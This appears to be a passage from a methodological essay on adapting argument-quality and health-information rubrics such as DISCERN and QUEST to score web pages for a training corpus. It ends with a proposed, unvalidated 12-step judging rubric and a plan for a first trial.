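A neutral encyclopedia article about car-free streets may describe a dozen arguments without making any. The argumentativeness check should mark it as not arguing, and the judge should leave cogency and global sufficiency blank. Without the check, one judge might give it the lowest score for failing to rebut objections, and another the highest for covering both sides. A blank must not count as a zero, or the filter would remove good reference works. Criteria such as verifiability suit these pages better, because a judge can apply them whether or not the article argues. Wachsmuth and colleagues mention verifiability problems as one of the few quality flaws in Wikipedia articles that relate to argument.

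A tutorial on mending a bicycle tyre is less clear-cut. It might advise readers to use plastic levers because a screwdriver can puncture the inner tube. That sentence is an argument under GAQCorpus's rule that advice with reasons counts as one, but a single sentence doesn't justify scoring the whole tutorial. The check should be whether giving reasons for a conclusion is a main purpose of the page. A tutorial about why everyone should switch to tubeless tyres would pass, but ordinary repair instructions would not.

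The check can fail on satire. A page might propose banning pedestrians from Mill Lane so that drivers never have to brake. This is a terrible argument for favouring cars if read literally, but it may be a clever argument for closing the street to cars if read as satire. The ironic post in GAQCorpus divided three linguists in this way. If two judges write down opposite conclusions before scoring, the page should go unscored. The judges should be different models or people, because two runs of the same model may make the same mistake.

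A comment thread may have 40 authors and no shared conclusion. If the crawler has kept posts and comments apart, it is sensible to score them separately, as *What Pulls the Strings?* does. A score for the whole thread would need a different definition. Wachsmuth and colleagues cite the philosopher Daniel Cohen, who judges a debate by whether the participants have sufficiently answered all the questions and objections. If one commenter asks how shops would receive deliveries and another explains that vans could enter before ten, the thread does well by that standard, even though neither comment would score highly alone.

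The scheme is weakest on well-cited, one-sided advocacy. A campaign's page might cite twelve real studies in which street closures helped local shops and omit nine in which they didn't. Its argument would look sufficient to any judge who didn't know about the omitted studies, and the page could even earn a good score for global sufficiency by rebutting a few weak objections. A question about balance catches cruder cases. *Quality Assessment of Medical Institutions' Websites Regarding Prescription Drug Misuse* rated 87 websites offering certain diabetes drugs for weight loss. They averaged 3.96 out of 5 for explaining how treatments work, but below 2 for balance, identifying their sources and mentioning uncertainty.

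Conversely, several dimensions would penalise a careful review that finds the evidence insufficient. Suppose it examines 30 studies of street closures and concludes that nobody can yet say whether shops benefit. A judge who takes the conclusion to be "closures help shops" will find the support too weak. The review would also score low on global relevance, because it leaves the issue open, and on effectiveness, because it is unlikely to win anyone over to either side. The judge has to recognise that the conclusion is about the state of the evidence, and that the 30 studies may support this conclusion very well.

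### Three epistemic virtues

A builder who wants careful reasoning probably cares especially about citing evidence, expressing no more confidence than the evidence supports, and describing opponents fairly. None of the taxonomy's dimensions exactly matches any of these habits.

Citing evidence falls partly under local acceptability, because a source can make a premise more believable, and partly under local sufficiency, because the conclusion may need data. Wachsmuth and colleagues also discuss evaluability, a measure from research on public comments about proposed laws. It covers whether writers provide the testimony or references that others need to assess their claims, yet they place it under rhetoric. The 2017 scores seem to depend little on citation. When Wachsmuth and Werner gave their model only evidence features (counts of links and of apparent premises and conclusions), the average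 error fell from 0.44 to 0.42 for cogency and from 0.46 to 0.44 for local acceptability, but didn't fall for credibility. This may be partly because few debate posts cite anything.

Health researchers ask about sources directly in DISCERN, a set of 15 questions and an overall rating for leaflets, articles and other publications about medical treatments. In *The DISCERN Handbook*, Charnock (1998) gives the top score on sources only to publications that cite evidence for their main claims in the text and list the full references at the end. Charnock warns that a high score doesn't mean the information is accurate, because checking that would require other sources. A corpus judge can't check accuracy either unless it can look up the references.

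Hedging has no dimension of its own. It might lower a document's clarity score, since the definition of clarity requires largely unambiguous language. A cautious author may also persuade fewer people. Local sufficiency comes closest to covering hedging, because a modest claim needs less support than a sweeping one. "Closing the street may reduce injuries" requires much less evidence than "closing the street will end injuries".

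QUEST's item on tone scores a page's caution from 0 to 2. A page gets 0 if it uses words such as "cure" and "guarantee" and discusses no limitations. It gets 1 for softer wording, such as "may help prevent", still without limitations, and 2 only if it also mentions limitations or contrary findings. Among the 20 pregnancy pages, 19 got a 1. Most used cautious words without explaining what was uncertain, so a judge that counted words like "may" would overrate them. A page can also hedge too much. Saying that smoking "might possibly" harm the lungs understates what doctors know.

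Global sufficiency rewards authors for rebutting opponents, not for describing them fairly. A strict judge of rebuttal would score an author who refutes a caricature above one who explains the other side accurately and admits that one of its points has no good answer. One of the low-scoring posts in *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* argues that people should have to pass an IQ test before having children. It concedes that some children of "morons" may turn out differently, but calls most of them "an endless line of parasites". The post received 1.0 for reasonableness because it didn't rebut the exception it raised and ignored the obvious ethical objections. If it had dealt with both, the insulting description would still be a serious fault, but the question about rebuttals wouldn't cover it.

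DISCERN's question on balance is more useful here. It tells raters to be wary of publications that discuss the advantages or disadvantages of one treatment without mentioning alternatives, rely mainly on single cases, or use alarming language. Raters should also ignore what they know about the author, because respected doctors and charities can produce poor information. A separate question on uncertainty gives credit for discussing gaps in knowledge and disagreements among experts.

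People can agree well on items like these. In *The QUEST for quality online health information*, Robillard, Jun and colleagues (2018) had pairs of raters score 16 articles on treating Alzheimer's disease and 29 on preventing it. Kappa ranged from 0.74 to 1.0 across the items, with 0.91 and 0.95 for tone. These figures are far higher than those for most argument dimensions, but the samples are small and cover one disease. Raters of the diabetes-drug websites reached an average kappa of 0.66 with DISCERN. In DISCERN's own trials, members of self-help groups reached only 0.23, and the 1999 paper *DISCERN* reports higher agreement among people with experience using the tool. A model would need tests on far more varied pages before anyone could expect similar results on a web crawl.

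### Would selecting for effectiveness favour persuasion over merit?

A corpus selected for effectiveness would contain more persuasive writing, with or without merit, and a language model trained on it might learn to write persuasively for any position, good or bad. Some of what persuades people has little to do with merit. Wachsmuth and colleagues review research that found that an author's reputation affects persuasion in online forums, and that attacking the other side in formal debates tends to work better than relying on one's own arguments.

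Effectiveness includes clarity and arrangement, which help honest writers too. A sound argument is useless to a reader who can't follow it, and Wachsmuth and colleagues call clarity a prerequisite for persuading by argument. They also cite a study in which stronger evidence correlated with greater persuasiveness. Effectiveness and cogency are closely correlated in their corpus, so selecting for one would mostly select for the other.

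However, that link may partly be a halo effect, and it comes from arguments by amateur debaters, who have less practice than advertisers and campaigners at making a weak case attractive. Clarity doesn't guarantee merit either. *Assessing the quality of information provided on websites selling Kratom* used DISCERN to rate 51 sites that sell this plant-based drug in Canada. On average, the sites scored above 3 out of 5 only on the two questions about having clear aims and achieving them. They averaged below 2.5 on each of the other 13 questions.

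None of the studies discussed so far tested this concern by training a model on text selected for effectiveness and measuring whether it argued more persuasively for false or weak claims. A fair test would compare models trained on two sets of pages, one high in effectiveness and one low, with the same topics and similar cogency scores. Until someone runs that test, a builder can avoid most of the risk by scoring clarity and arrangement separately and leaving out effectiveness, credibility and emotional appeal.

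### A reworded rubric

The rubric below puts these verdicts into practice. It is a proposal that nobody has validated.

| Step | Instruction to the judge | Pages it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Authors | Does the page have one author or voice, or several? Score each contribution to a thread separately. | All |
| 2. Argumentativeness check | Is giving reasons for a conclusion a main purpose of the text? Reporting other people's arguments doesn't count. | All |
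| 3. Conclusion | Write in one sentence what the author wants readers to accept, and how firmly. | Pages that argue |
| 4. Support | List the main arguments and weight them. Then score how well the reasons in each one support its conclusion, from 1 to 5. | Pages that argue |
| 5. Sources | Could a reader trace the main factual claims to their sources? | Pages with claims that need a source |
| 6. Confidence | Does the wording match the strength of the evidence, without overstating or understating it? | Pages with claims that need evidence |
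| 7. Objections mentioned | Does the text mention an objection that an informed opponent would raise? | Pages that argue |
| 8. Opponents described | Would people who hold the opposing view accept the description of it? | Pages that describe an opposing view |
| 9. Objections answered | Does the text answer the objection, or admit what it can't answer? | Pages that mention an objection |
| 10. Clarity | Can a reader tell what the text says? Ignore spelling, accent and polish. | All |
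| 11. Order | Does each part come where a reader needs it? | All |
| 12. Abuse | Is the text free of insults and threats? | All |

The judge answers steps 5 to 12 with "no", "partly" or "yes", or with "not applicable" when the page lacks what the question assesses, for example when an encyclopedia article has no conclusion. "Cannot judge" is for pages that may have a conclusion the judge can't identify, as with the satire. DISCERN has similar rules. Raters skip the question about whether a publication achieves its aims if the publication states none. They may also leave out an irrelevant question, such as the one about what happens without treatment when the leaflet is about labour and birth.

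Suppose the Mill Lane page also says that drivers who complain about the detour "only care about themselves". The page mentions an objection, so it gets a "yes" at step 7. It gets a "no" at step 8 because those drivers wouldn't recognise this as their view, and a "no" at step 9 because it leaves out how long the detour is. A single score for global sufficiency wouldn't show which of these steps the page passed.

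*ArguAgent* (2026), a system for grouping students in science classes, combines similar steps into one scale from 0 to 4. An elaborated claim without cited evidence stays at level 1, and counterarguments count only at level 4, once the student has given evidence and explained how it supports the claim. On the web, this scale would give a thoughtful essay without citations the same low score as a rant, though it may suit a class learning to use evidence. The study reports 90.6% agreement to within one level. Two people choosing at random among five levels would agree that closely 52% of the time, and more often if most of the scores were close together.

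The "not applicable" option can make scores hard to compare across types of document. If a builder averages only the questions that apply, a clear, polite tutorial with no claims that need a source could get a perfect score from three easy questions, while an editorial would have to pass nine harder ones. The builder should therefore rank tutorials against tutorials and editorials against editorials, and decide separately how much of each to include.

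The validation of the health rubrics doesn't carry over to a new rubric that borrows from them. Charnock tells users to apply DISCERN in full and never to use its questions separately. Researchers have adapted it anyway. *Quality of web-based information at the beginning of a global pandemic*, for example, reworded the questions on treatment to cover ways of preventing COVID-19. Adapting a medical rubric to cover every subject on the web is a much larger change.

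A first trial could use a few hundred crawled pages, with extra examples of the six hard types. At least two trained people should score each page independently, and the researchers should report alpha for every step. They should also check how closely each score tracks page length, and whether steps 5 to 9 produce different results or repeat a single impression. Steps 2 and 3 need testing first, because judges who disagree about whether a page contains an argument, or about its main claim, will score different things in the later steps.
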